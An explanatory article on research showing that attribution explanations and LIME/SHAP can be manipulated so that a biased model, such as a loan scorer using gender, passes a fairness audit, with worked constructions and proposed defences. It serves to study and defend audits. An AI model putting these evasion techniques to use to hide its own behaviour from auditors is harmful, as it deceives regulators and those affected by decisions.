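# Christopher J. Anders on manipulable explanations and what they mean for auditing AI models

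## What did Anders and his colleagues show about explanations of a model's decisions?

A bank that uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans may have to justify a refusal to the applicant or to a regulator. One way is to show which facts about the applicant counted most in the decision. If income and debts counted most and gender hardly at all, the bank can present this as evidence that the refusal was fair. The law may sometimes require this kind of explanation.

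Many modern models, neural networks above all, are too large for anyone to read the reasons off directly, so the bank's list comes from a second procedure that runs on the finished model. The result is a post-hoc explanation: an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces after training, and that is not part of the model's own design. A common kind comes from attribution methods, which give each input feature (a field on the loan form, a pixel in an image) a score for its part in the decision. Anders and his colleagues studied four of them:

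- The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay put.
- Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's own value. In a linear model the product is exactly what the feature contributes to the output.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input.
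- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and passes the score back through the network, layer by layer, until it has divided the score among the inputs.

An audit is an examination of a model by someone other than its developer, who may have reason to hide faults. The law restricts decisions based on protected attributes such as gender and race, so a developer whose model relies on them has a motive to make its explanations hide this. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called this practice fairwashing in *Fairwashing* (2019). *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) analysed a version in which the developer explains an unfair model with a second, fairer model that mostly agrees with it. An auditor can guard against that by insisting on a standard attribution method. This defence doesn't work against the version that Anders and his colleagues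 address, because the developer applies a standard attribution method correctly but has doctored the model.

Christopher J. Anders was a doctoral and then postdoctoral researcher in TU Berlin's Machine Learning Group from November 2018 to June 2024, according to his TU Berlin staff page, *Dr. Christopher J. Anders*. He worked there on the robustness of attribution methods and on spurious correlations in trained models. He then moved to RIKEN AIP, a research institute in Tokyo, whose team page *Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan (Ph.D.)* lists him as a research scientist.

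### What came before

Anders, Plamen Pasliev, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Klaus-Robert Müller and Pan Kessel published the result in 2020 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Four of the five had published an attack on explanations the year before. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered the input and left the model unchanged. They made barely visible changes to the pixels of a dog photograph until the explanation for the dog matched the explanation for a cat, while the network's output stayed approximately constant. This attack is troubling for a doctor who reads explanations of scans, but it is impractical for the bank, which would have to tamper with each applicant's data.

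Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the model instead. They started with a network that predicts people's income, for which layer-wise relevance propagation gave race and sex high importance. They then trained it further with a penalty on that importance. The new network had essentially the same accuracy, but its explanation hid the bias. They imagined a developer who finds such a bias, doesn't bother to fix it, and submits the manipulated model to a regulator who has never seen the original. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, comparable manipulations reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

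Heo and colleagues had shown by experiment that explanations can be manipulated in certain ways, for instance by pushing them towards the edge of the picture, but it remained open why this works and how far it can go. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) credit this work as a crucial inspiration. They conclude that explanations can be manipulated almost arbitrarily, and that the reason has to do with where real data lie.

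### The data manifold

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static. Recognisable handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of it, and neighbouring digits differ in only a few ways, such as a thicker stroke, more slant or a wider loop. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) describes the manifold hypothesis as the idea that high-dimensional data often concentrate near low-dimensional manifolds. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, of any number of dimensions. The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface, within the space of all possible inputs, on which real data lie, and everything away from it is off-manifold.

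Training examples all come from the surface, so they determine how the model's output should change from one plausible digit to another, but not how it should change when an input moves off the surface into static. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour at such inputs as extrapolation. The gradient at a digit has 784 components and covers every direction, including those that lead into static. If the surface has 30 dimensions, the data determine the gradient in only 30 directions, and in the other 754 it depends on chance or on whoever trains the model.

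### The theorem

The theorem applies to data that lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions, with d much smaller than D. For any model with bounded explanation scores and any target explanation, there is another model that gives exactly the same output at every point of the surface, and whose explanation at each point differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. Anders and colleagues rescale all scores to run from −0.5 to 0.5, so the squared error on a single feature can never exceed 1. This rescaling preserves the features' relative importance.

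The proof is easiest to follow in the plane. Suppose that all data lie on the horizontal axis, where y = 0, and that the original model computes f(x). Let a second model compute f(x) + v·y. The added term is zero on the axis, so the two models agree on all data. In the vertical direction, though, the second model has slope v, which can be any number and can even vary from one data point to the next. The general case repeats this construction in every direction that leaves the surface containing the data. If the surface is curved, one first straightens it patch by patch, then adds the extra term on each patch and blends the patches with weights that sum to one everywhere. Because this sum is constant, the blending preserves the chosen slopes.

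The new gradient equals the target exactly in the D − d directions off the surface, so these contribute no error. The gradient has to stay as it was in the d directions along the surface, and each of these contributes an error of at most 1. Averaging over the D features gives the bound d/D.

For their experiments on small greyscale images, Anders and his colleagues used a surface of 30 dimensions. They chose 30 by checking how well that many directions could reconstruct an image. Each image has 784 pixels, so d/D, the ratio of surface dimensions to pixels, is about 0.04. For comparison, two unrelated explanations with scores spread evenly over the permitted range would differ by about 0.17 on average. That figure is calculated from the range alone and does not appear in the paper.

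The figure of 30 is uncertain, however. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated the dimension of a data set from the distances between neighbouring images. They got 7 to 13 for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and 13 to 26 for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Later methods give much larger numbers. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that maximum-likelihood estimates, the kind Pope and colleagues used, were severely too low. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimates the dimension of MNIST at about 97. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), the estimates for the digit 1 alone range from about 8 to 85, depending on the estimator.

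At 97 dimensions, d/D rises to about 0.12, close to the 0.17 of unrelated explanations, so the guarantee is considerably weaker. This probably matters less than it seems, because the bound assumes the worst case, in which every fixed direction misses its target by the full width of the scale, and even at 97 dimensions seven in eight directions remain free. The other half of the theorem, that the two models agree exactly on the data, holds for any d below D.

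A more serious doubt is whether real data lie exactly on a surface or only near one. Pope and colleagues call the manifold hypothesis controversial for natural images, and concede that one can't be sure a given data set resembles a sample from a manifold. If the data lie only near a surface, training does constrain the model a little in the directions off it, and "exactly the same output" holds only approximately.

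The theorem also covers fewer explanation methods than the paper's experiments. Anders and colleagues prove it for the gradient, for gradient times input, and for one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation in networks with the common ReLU activation. They tested Integrated Gradients but did not prove the theorem for it. A later case from time-series analysis suggests that the same mechanism affects Integrated Gradients. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two models that agree on all real data and in which a certain variable has no direct influence on the outcome. The second model's output does respond to that variable off the manifold. All four gradient-based methods in the comparison, including Integrated Gradients, wrongly gave the variable a nonzero score in the second model.

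### The loan model

Anders and his colleagues give an example that involves no curved surfaces. A bank scores applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and by income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so income can never outweigh gender. If the bank lends whenever the score is positive, every man gets a loan and every woman is refused. The gradient explanation of this model is just its list of weights, so anyone who looks at it sees the discrimination at once.

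The bank now adds a third field, taxes paid, which in this simplified example always equals 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add 1000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Gender's share of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Added weights | 0 | 400 | −1000 | |
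| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | about 0.06% |

The shares are calculated from the paper's weights (each weight's size divided by the sum of all three sizes) and don't appear in the paper as numbers. A woman with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in taxes has an original score of −0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85 and a manipulated score of −0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = −0.85. She is still refused for the same reason, but the explanation now points to her finances.

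The new explanation is accurate in the sense that the manipulated model's output would change sharply if an applicant's income rose while her taxes stayed the same. No such applicant exists, because the tax rule links the two, but the gradient is calculated without that constraint.

The manipulated model's weight on gender is still 0.9. Men and women occur at every income, so gender varies along the data surface, and the manipulated model has to match the original in directions along that surface. The bank has only made the 0.9 a small share of the total, so the trick depends on a display that shows shares, as the paper's charts do, rather than raw scores. Anyone who could flip the gender entry and rerun the model would see the decision flip too. To reduce the weight on gender to zero, the bank would need a field that duplicates gender, such as a form of address (Mr or Ms), and could then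 shift the 0.9 onto that field.

The example is oversimplified, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge. Its three features vary in only two dimensions, so d/D is two thirds, and at that ratio the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The data are also synthetic, because the licences of the two real credit data sets they first used did not permit publication. And a weight of −1000 on taxes would make any analyst suspicious. A neural network has so many weights that no single one would reveal the manipulation like this, so the image experiments support the argument more strongly.

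### The image experiments

Nobody can write down a formula for the manipulated model when the model is a neural network and the surface is curved, so Anders and his colleagues approximated it. They took a copy of the original network and trained it further, both to give the same outputs as the original on the training images and to produce a chosen picture, the number 42, as its explanation. They did this on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR10.

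The manipulation worked on all three, and on images the networks had not seen in training. Whatever the image showed, the explanation was a recognisable 42. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the match between explanation and target was around 0.8. In the paper's printed examples, a single manipulated network produced the 42 under the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, so an auditor who switched between these methods for a second opinion would have got the same misleading explanation from each. The manipulation also worked on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method described in a 2015 paper that Müller co-wrote.

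Manipulating the networks reduced their accuracy slightly. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications for the original networks and for those manipulated against each method.

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Manipulated: gradient | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Manipulated: gradient times input | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
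| Manipulated: Integrated Gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| Manipulated: layer-wise relevance propagation | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

Anders and his colleagues say in the main text that accuracy changed by "about 0.2 percent". That is fair for the two greyscale datasets, where the largest drop is 0.24 points, but it understates the change on CIFAR10. Accuracy there fell from 92.47% to between 91.53% and 92.08%, a loss of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points. CIFAR10 has 10,000 test images, so the manipulated network with the largest drop must have decided differently from the original on at least 94 of them. The class probabilities of the original and manipulated networks also differ more on CIFAR10, with a mean squared difference between 0.006 and 0.009, compared with about 0.001 on MNIST.

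The abstract's phrase "same behavior on the data" holds exactly in the theorem but only approximately in practice, least closely on the dataset with the most complicated images of the three. An auditor who had both networks could tell them apart, but one who had only the manipulated network would see a classifier that is right about 92% of the time and have nothing to compare it to. The experiments don't show how closely the method could preserve the outputs of a large modern network, although Heo and colleagues had already manipulated full-size ImageNet models, with less control over the explanation and a somewhat greater loss of accuracy.

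The later paper *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) still treats the fragility of gradient-based attribution, under changes to the input or the model, as well documented, and looks for remedies. Anders and colleagues proposed their own remedy, which keeps only the part of an explanation that points along the data manifold. Without it, a developer can set an explanation almost at will while leaving the model's decisions unchanged, so a fair bank and an unfair one could both present an explanation that looks fair. They therefore concluded that widely used explanation methods "should not be used as proof" that a decision process is fair.

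## How does the result differ from "Fooling LIME and SHAP", and do citations report it accurately?

An auditor needs a copy of the network to use the attribution methods that Anders and his colleagues manipulated. Regulators and customers may only be able to submit an application and see the decision. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, suit this restricted access because they explain a decision by querying the model on altered copies of the input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can fool these methods as well. They presented the work in February 2020. Anders and his colleagues published later that year and don't cite it. Both papers describe a developer who submits a doctored model, and some later authors have confused the two papers.

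### Artificial applicants

To explain why a bank refused one applicant, LIME makes many copies of her data, adds random noise to every field, and records the model's decision on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to these decisions, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Its coefficients are the explanation. The version of SHAP that Slack and colleagues attacked also fits a linear model, but it makes the copies by replacing a random selection of fields with typical values from the data, and weights them by a rule from game theory. Under this rule, the coefficients must add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the average result.

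Many of these copies describe people who could not exist, such as a loan applicant whose income has risen but whose taxes have not changed. When Slack and colleagues plotted real criminal-justice records alongside LIME's altered copies, the two sets of points spread out very differently, so a program can learn to tell them apart.

The developer can build such a program into the submitted model. The program sends inputs that look real to the biased model and those that look artificial to a harmless one. Real applicants then get biased decisions, but LIME and SHAP explain the harmless model because they rely mostly on artificial inputs. In the bank's case, the program could simply check whether taxes equal 0.4 times income.

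### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS (records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, labelled by their risk of reoffending), Communities and Crime (1,994 American communities, labelled by whether violent crime is above the median) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The biased models decided by race alone on the first two datasets and by gender alone on German Credit. The harmless models decided by one or two decoy features. On COMPAS and Communities and Crime, these were invented columns with no correlation to race. On German Credit, the decoy was an existing field, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

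The first three columns of figures give the percentage of explanations in which the protected attribute no longer ranked first. The last two give the percentage of real cases on which the manipulated model made the same decision the biased model would have made. All figures come from the tenth of each dataset that Slack and colleagues held out for testing.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decisions, LIME version | Same decisions, SHAP version |
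|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100 | 84 | 67 | 100 | 91 |
| Communities and Crime | 100 | 100 | 71 | 100 | 75 |
| German Credit | 91 | 85 | no test | 100 | 80 |

LIME failed almost completely. For one defendant, its coefficient on race went from −0.42 to 0, and its coefficient on the decoy from 0 to 0.42. Adding a second decoy didn't help the auditor, because the two decoys then took the top two places in nearly every LIME explanation.

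SHAP held up better. With one decoy, race still ranked first for about one COMPAS defendant in six, and with two decoys for about one in three. Slack and colleagues attribute the second figure to the requirement that SHAP's scores add up to a fixed total. When no single feature settles the decision, SHAP tends to spread the total over several features, including race. An auditor who ran SHAP on a hundred defendants would therefore see race at the top often enough to ask questions. Slack and colleagues make a stronger claim in the paper's introduction, where they say that the explanations do not flag the protected attribute as important for any test case.

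The SHAP version also made different decisions from the biased model on a quarter of the real communities in Communities and Crime. This can only happen when the built-in check misclassifies a real input as artificial, so the check must have failed on at least a quarter of them. It probably failed on more, because the harmless model will sometimes make the same decision as the biased one by chance. As a result, the developer's model discriminates less consistently than intended.

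The attack also depends on the developer guessing which method the auditor will use. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had varying success against LIME. Changing a method's settings helped the auditor much less than switching methods. The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of settings for how heavily nearby copies count.

### Three attacks and their common cause

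In the 2019 paper that Anders co-wrote, the attacker is anyone who can tamper with the input, and the developer may be honest. Dombrowski and colleagues tested the attack on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for each of six attribution methods. The network's classification stayed the same every time, and its outputs typically changed by on the order of 0.001.

| | Dombrowski and colleagues | Anders and colleagues | Slack and colleagues |
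|---|---|---|---|
| Who is dishonest | Anyone able to tamper with the input | The developer | The developer |
| What the attacker alters | One input at a time | The weights of the model | The model, by adding a check and a harmless second model |
| Methods fooled | Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, pattern attribution | Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation | LIME and SHAP |
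| Test data | Photographs | Small images and a synthetic loan table | Tables of real defendants, communities and borrowers |

Both attacks exploit the developer's freedom to change the model off the data manifold. The gradient depends on the model's slopes at a real input, whereas LIME and SHAP depend on its outputs at points some distance away.

Because of this difference, neither attack implies the other. A developer could change the slopes at the data points but keep the model's original behaviour a short way off the surface, which would fool the gradient and leave LIME's queries mostly unaffected. Or the developer could leave a thin layer around the data untouched and change everything beyond it, which would fool LIME but not change the gradient.

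Dombrowski and colleagues explain their attack in terms of curvature. On a hillside, the steepest direction is at right angles to the contour line, so where the contour bends sharply, a few steps along it can change the steepest direction a lot while the height stays the same. A network's gradient works the same way, with the output as the height. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for networks with smoothed activations, the gradient's direction can change by no more than the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the contour.

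This probably involves the data manifold too. Barely visible noise is likely to push a photograph off the manifold, where training does little to control how sharply the contours bend. But the 2019 paper doesn't make that argument, and a network could also bend sharply along the manifold. The common cause is therefore well supported for the two attacks on models but only plausible for the attack on inputs.

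The two attacks on models also differ in how easily an auditor could find them. An auditor who could inspect the model that Slack and colleagues describe would find two models and a switch between them. The networks that Anders and his colleagues retrained have no such separate part, so access to the weights helps an auditor less. But the image experiments by Anders and his colleagues involve no protected attribute, and their only example of hidden discrimination is the synthetic loan table. Slack and colleagues demonstrated hidden discrimination on data about real people, so their results are more direct evidence about fairness audits.

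In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji and colleagues left the input and the model unchanged and searched for a fairer-looking list of if-then rules to present as the model's explanation. Heo and colleagues retrained their model but did not give a theorem.

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, come closest to joining the two kinds of attack. They retrained networks on tables of personal data with a penalty on the gradient with respect to one protected attribute. On census data, gender was no longer ranked among the most important features for thousands of people, under LIME and three gradient-based methods, and the networks lost little accuracy. They also report success against SHAP, but they used a gradient-based approximation of it, not the version that Slack and colleagues attacked.

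### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem Anders and his colleagues proved doesn't cover LIME or SHAP, because it controls only the model's slopes at the data points. It also assumes a model with well-defined slopes. A credit scorer made of decision trees gives the same output over whole ranges of income and then jumps, so its slopes are zero almost everywhere and nobody would use them as an explanation.

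The lack of a proof for LIME doesn't make LIME safe. LIME would recover much the same misleading weights from the bank's manipulated score, because that score is itself linear.

The result is also limited for tables with few features. In the loan example, the bound d/D is 2/3, although unrelated explanations differ by only about 0.17. Larger tables do not necessarily avoid this problem. The Adult census data, which Aïvodji and Dimanov both used with their colleagues, have 14 attributes, including age, education and occupation. The bound would fall below 0.17 only if these attributes varied in no more than two dimensions, which is hard to believe.

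The figure of 2/3 counts gender as a direction along the data surface, which is right for the bank's linear model. Because gender takes only two values in the example, a nonlinear model can be flat in the gender field at both values and still treat men and women differently. That lowers the ratio to 1/3, which is still too high to guarantee anything useful. Dimanov and colleagues relied on the same property of nonlinear models. They checked that their retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with the protected attribute held constant, which suggests that the retrained networks still used the attribute.

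The theorem's bound is too weak to show how far someone could manipulate a model trained on a small table, so an auditor has to get that evidence from experiments. The weak bound doesn't protect the bank's customers from manipulation.

### What later papers credit to whom

Baniecki and Biecek's (2023) survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguishes between the papers. It sorts attacks by what the attacker changes, listing Dombrowski and colleagues' attack as changing the data and those by the teams of Heo, Dimanov and Anders as retraining the model. It puts the attack on LIME and SHAP in a separate category because that attack works with any kind of model. The survey correctly lists only gradient and propagation methods for Anders and colleagues.

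Several recent papers also describe the attack on LIME and SHAP accurately. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) traces it to altered inputs that lie outside the data manifold, and distinguishes it from fairwashing that uses a second, simpler model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates the attack and explains that the manipulated models behave differently only off the manifold. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) correctly credits Heo and colleagues with retraining models and Slack and colleagues with the attack on LIME and SHAP. However, it overstates the result by adding that the attack can "arbitrarily control" both methods, since race often remained the top feature under SHAP. The abstract by Slack and colleagues does invite that reading.

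Other papers describe a real attack but credit it to the wrong people. *ExpProof* (2025) presents a cryptographic protocol that lets a company prove it computed an explanation correctly while keeping its model secret. *ExpProof* concedes that this can't stop a developer from training a model to produce innocuous explanations, but for that kind of attack it cites Aïvodji and colleagues, who didn't change the model. The work of Heo, Dimanov or Anders would have been a suitable citation.

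*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* cites Slack and colleagues as part of its evidence that gradient-based attribution is fragile, but they tested no gradient-based method and left that question to future research. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the attack on LIME and SHAP accurately, but it attributes results on Grad-CAM to the 2019 input attack. Grad-CAM, an image-explanation method, is not among the six methods Dombrowski and colleagues tested.

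These slips do little harm, since the attacks exist and only the names are wrong. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) make a more serious error in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, because they misstate the result. They write in the introduction that Anders and colleagues "proved an impossibility result" that no axiomatic post-hoc method can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. They later add that Anders and colleagues proved that no post-hoc method can fix the problem.

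Anders and colleagues proved neither claim. They set out no axioms for explanation methods and do not mention fairness in their theorem. They prove only that manipulated models exist for certain methods. An impossibility result would have to rule out every method, including the projected explanation they propose in the same paper. Under the theorem's assumptions, the projected gradient is identical for the original and manipulated models, so the theorem's construction does not fool this post-hoc method.

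Popoola and Sheppard partly correct themselves in their section on manipulation, where they write that the work shows "specific attack constructions rather than a universal impossibility theorem". But their summary table still lists it under "Impossibility".

They then state a broader proposition about methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and say that its proof adapts the approach of Anders and of Aïvodji. The model in their proof sketch behaves like an unfair model on real data and like a fair one on the auditor's queries. That is the construction of Slack and colleagues. The survey also misreports the subjects of Slack and colleagues' experiments as income and recidivism, when they were recidivism, violent crime and credit.

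## How well do the proposed defences work?

Anders and colleagues proposed a projected explanation, which discards the directions that leave the data manifold, where a dishonest developer can manipulate the explanation freely. In the loan example, the tax rule puts all real applicants on a plane, and the bank's added weights point in the one direction that leaves it. Projection removes the part of the weights that points in that direction, so the original and manipulated models have the same explanation.

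| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Gender's share of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | about 0.06% |
| Either model after projection | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 88% |

The projected figures follow from the paper's weights, although the paper itself shows them only as a chart.

The same holds on a curved surface, because models that agree everywhere on it also have the same slopes along it. This covers the gradient, and gradient times input if the auditor projects the gradient before multiplying. It doesn't cover Integrated Gradients, because the half-dark images between the black baseline and the real image mostly lie off the surface, where models that agree on the data can still differ. Anders and colleagues projected those gradients as well, using the directions estimated at the real image, and found that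 this helped in practice.

### Finding the manifold

For photographs, nobody has a formula like the tax rule, so an auditor has to estimate the manifold's directions from examples. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues took each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. This works if the neighbours are slight variations of the image, such as the same shoe with a higher heel.

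On CIFAR10, the nearest neighbours were quite different pictures, so Anders and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Small changes to the code produce small, realistic changes to the rebuilt image, and these give the directions along the manifold. They prove that the directions are correct for an autoencoder that rebuilds every image perfectly and produces nothing unrealistic, but they have no proof for real autoencoders.

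The CIFAR10 estimate took about 48 hours on four GPUs. Anders and colleagues call the task "expensive and challenging" for data like ImageNet, and the 2020 paper contains no ImageNet results. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, while a standard ImageNet input has about 150,000, so the experiments provide little evidence about projection at the scale of modern image models.

Anders and his colleagues tested the defence against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence in use. They trained new networks to make the projected explanation show the number 42. Projected explanations were much harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, though not completely immune, and this remained true on FashionMNIST when the training put more than twice as much weight on reaching the target. If the manifold had been known perfectly and the outputs had stayed exactly the same, the attack could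 not have changed the projected gradient at all, so any success must have come from small changes in the outputs or errors in the estimated directions.

### When the guarantee fails

Even small changes in output are a problem, because a function's slope can change a lot while its output barely changes. Two functions can also agree at every data point and still have different slopes there, because the data points are separate.

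The loan example can show this with a trick that is not in the paper. Suppose the bank records incomes in steps of 0.001 on its scale from 0 to 1, and adds a fast ripple, 0.01 × sin(2000π × income), to the score. The ripple is zero at every recorded income, so no applicant's score changes, but the score's slope with respect to income rises by about 63 for every applicant. The projected explanation becomes roughly (0.9, 54, 22), and gender's share drops from 88% to about 1%. An auditor could still catch the bank by comparing real applicants with neighbouring incomes, whose scores would hardly differ despite the steep slope. Such ripples may also be hard to train into a large network, which would fit the limited success of the adaptive attack.

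Gender causes a different difficulty because it takes only two values in the example. Strictly, the applicants lie on two separate line segments, one for men and one for women, with nobody on the plane between them. Two applicants of the same gender are never more than about 1.1 apart in the example's units, whereas a man and a woman are always at least 2 apart. In a data set of reasonable size, a woman's nearest neighbours would therefore all be women. A line fitted through them would run along income and taxes only, and the projected explanation would be (0, 0.086, 0.034), which gives gender no weight. Anders and colleagues avoid this problem in their calculation by taking the plane from the tax rule. An auditor who applied their nearest-neighbour method to a table of real people would have to deal with the problem, since protected attributes are often categories.

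### True to the model or true to the data

Even when the manifold is known exactly, projection doesn't show which features a model uses. In the table above, it gives taxes a weight of 0.034, although the original model ignores them. Taxes rise with income in the data, so projection attributes some of income's effect to taxes.

This matters more when another field stands in for gender. Suppose the bank also records a form of address, coded 1 for Mr and −1 for Ms, that always equals gender in the data. One model puts a weight of 0.9 on gender and ignores the form of address, and another does the reverse. Projection gives both models weights of (0.45, 0.45) on the two fields. (This follows from the definition; the example is not in the 2020 paper.) The bank could exploit this by adding ten such duplicates, so that projection spreads the 0.9 over eleven fields at about 0.08 each, just below the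 weight on income. An auditor would have to notice that the eleven fields belong together and add up their weights.

Researchers disagree about whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". An attribution that is true to the model describes the features that the model's calculation uses, including its response to applicants who could not exist. The ordinary gradient is of this kind, and it correctly shows that the manipulated loan model has a weight of −1000 on taxes. An attribution that is true to the data, such as a projected one, describes how decisions vary among real cases. Projection cannot distinguish a bank that feeds gender into its model from one that uses the form of address instead, which matters if a rule forbids using gender as an input. But if the question is whether women fare worse than men with the same income, it seems right that both models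 get the same explanation, because they treat every real applicant identically.

### Smoothing

The 2019 paper that Anders co-wrote proposed a different defence, against people who tamper with inputs. A network with ReLU activations consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and its gradient jumps at each kink. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the kinks with curves and calculated the explanation on this smoothed copy, while the original network went on making the decisions. A parameter β sets how sharp the curves are, and a value of about 1 worked well. Smoothing limits the curvature, so their bound on how far the gradient's direction can change now depends on β. Between two nearby inputs with the same output,

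change in explanation ≤ β × C × distance between the inputs.

The bound on how much an explanation can change is the product of β, a constant C that depends on the network's weights, and the distance between the two inputs along the contour. Halving β therefore halves the largest change that the bound allows. Because the distance follows the contour, it can be much longer than the straight line between two photographs that look the same.

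Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed explanations directly, with 100 targeted attempts per method. The manipulated explanations resembled the attacker's target less than they did without smoothing, and the changes to the photographs were as visible as before or slightly more visible. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, worked about as well. It typically needs 10 to 50 copies, while β-smoothing needs a single pass through the network.

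These defences do not constrain a dishonest model owner. The owner sets the weights, which determine C. More fundamentally, the bound compares one model's explanations at two inputs, and the bank can mislead without those explanations differing. Its manipulated loan score is a linear formula, so it has no kinks to smooth and gives every applicant the same misleading gradient.

The same objection applies to most work on robust explanations, which measures whether similar inputs get similar explanations. The manipulated loan model would get a perfect score for gradient stability on any test of this kind. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a lower bound on this stability that depends on how smooth the model is, and gives an example where training a network to be smoother made its SHAP explanations more consistent. *What Makes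 a Good Explanation?* (2022) summarises the literature as finding that robust models have more robust explanations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) compared explanations for each test case with those for ten slightly altered neighbours. On three datasets, the differences approached zero as SmoothGrad averaged over more noisy copies of each input. The neighbours were random, so the experiment doesn't show how well SmoothGrad resists an attacker.

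### Repairing LIME and SHAP

An auditor can look for signs of the attack by Slack and colleagues. The attack sends artificial inputs to a harmless model, which may accept an artificial copy of a refused applicant even though the model used for real applicants refuses everyone like her.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, built a detector for this mismatch. The auditor collects real cases and gets the model's decision on each. For every artificial copy that LIME or SHAP makes, the detector finds the nearest real cases and flags the copy as suspicious if those with the opposite decision are much closer than those with the same one. Models without an attack also produce some mismatches, since many copies are unrealistic, so the score compares how often mismatches occur among copies and among real cases. A higher score suggests an attack.

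They tested it on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used. Where a cell has two scores, the first is for attacks with one decoy feature and the second is for attacks with two.

| Dataset | LIME, honest model | LIME, attack | SHAP, honest model | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

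For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separates the attacked models from the honest ones, but for LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer took these ranges from the results, but an auditor with a new dataset would have to choose a threshold beforehand. With LIME, an honest lender's model could easily be classed as attacked.

They also used the detector to repair explanations, by throwing out suspicious copies and making new ones until enough remained. On COMPAS with two decoys, this raised LIME's score for identifying the features the model really used from 0.10 to 0.31, the same as for an honest model. SHAP's score rose from 0.24 to 0.26, compared with 0.29 for an honest model.

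The method needs real cases that the auditor has collected independently, which can be expensive, although a tenth of the COMPAS data worked nearly as well as all of it. It also requires many queries to the model, and Carmichael and Scheirer advise spreading them out so that the company doesn't become suspicious. They did not consider a developer who uses the attack only some of the time.

Other researchers have tried to make the artificial copies more realistic. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, several such variants of LIME and SHAP weaken the attack. One lets an expert specify constraints that every copy must satisfy, which would suit the bank's tax rule. However, it works only on discrete data, and someone has to know the constraints.

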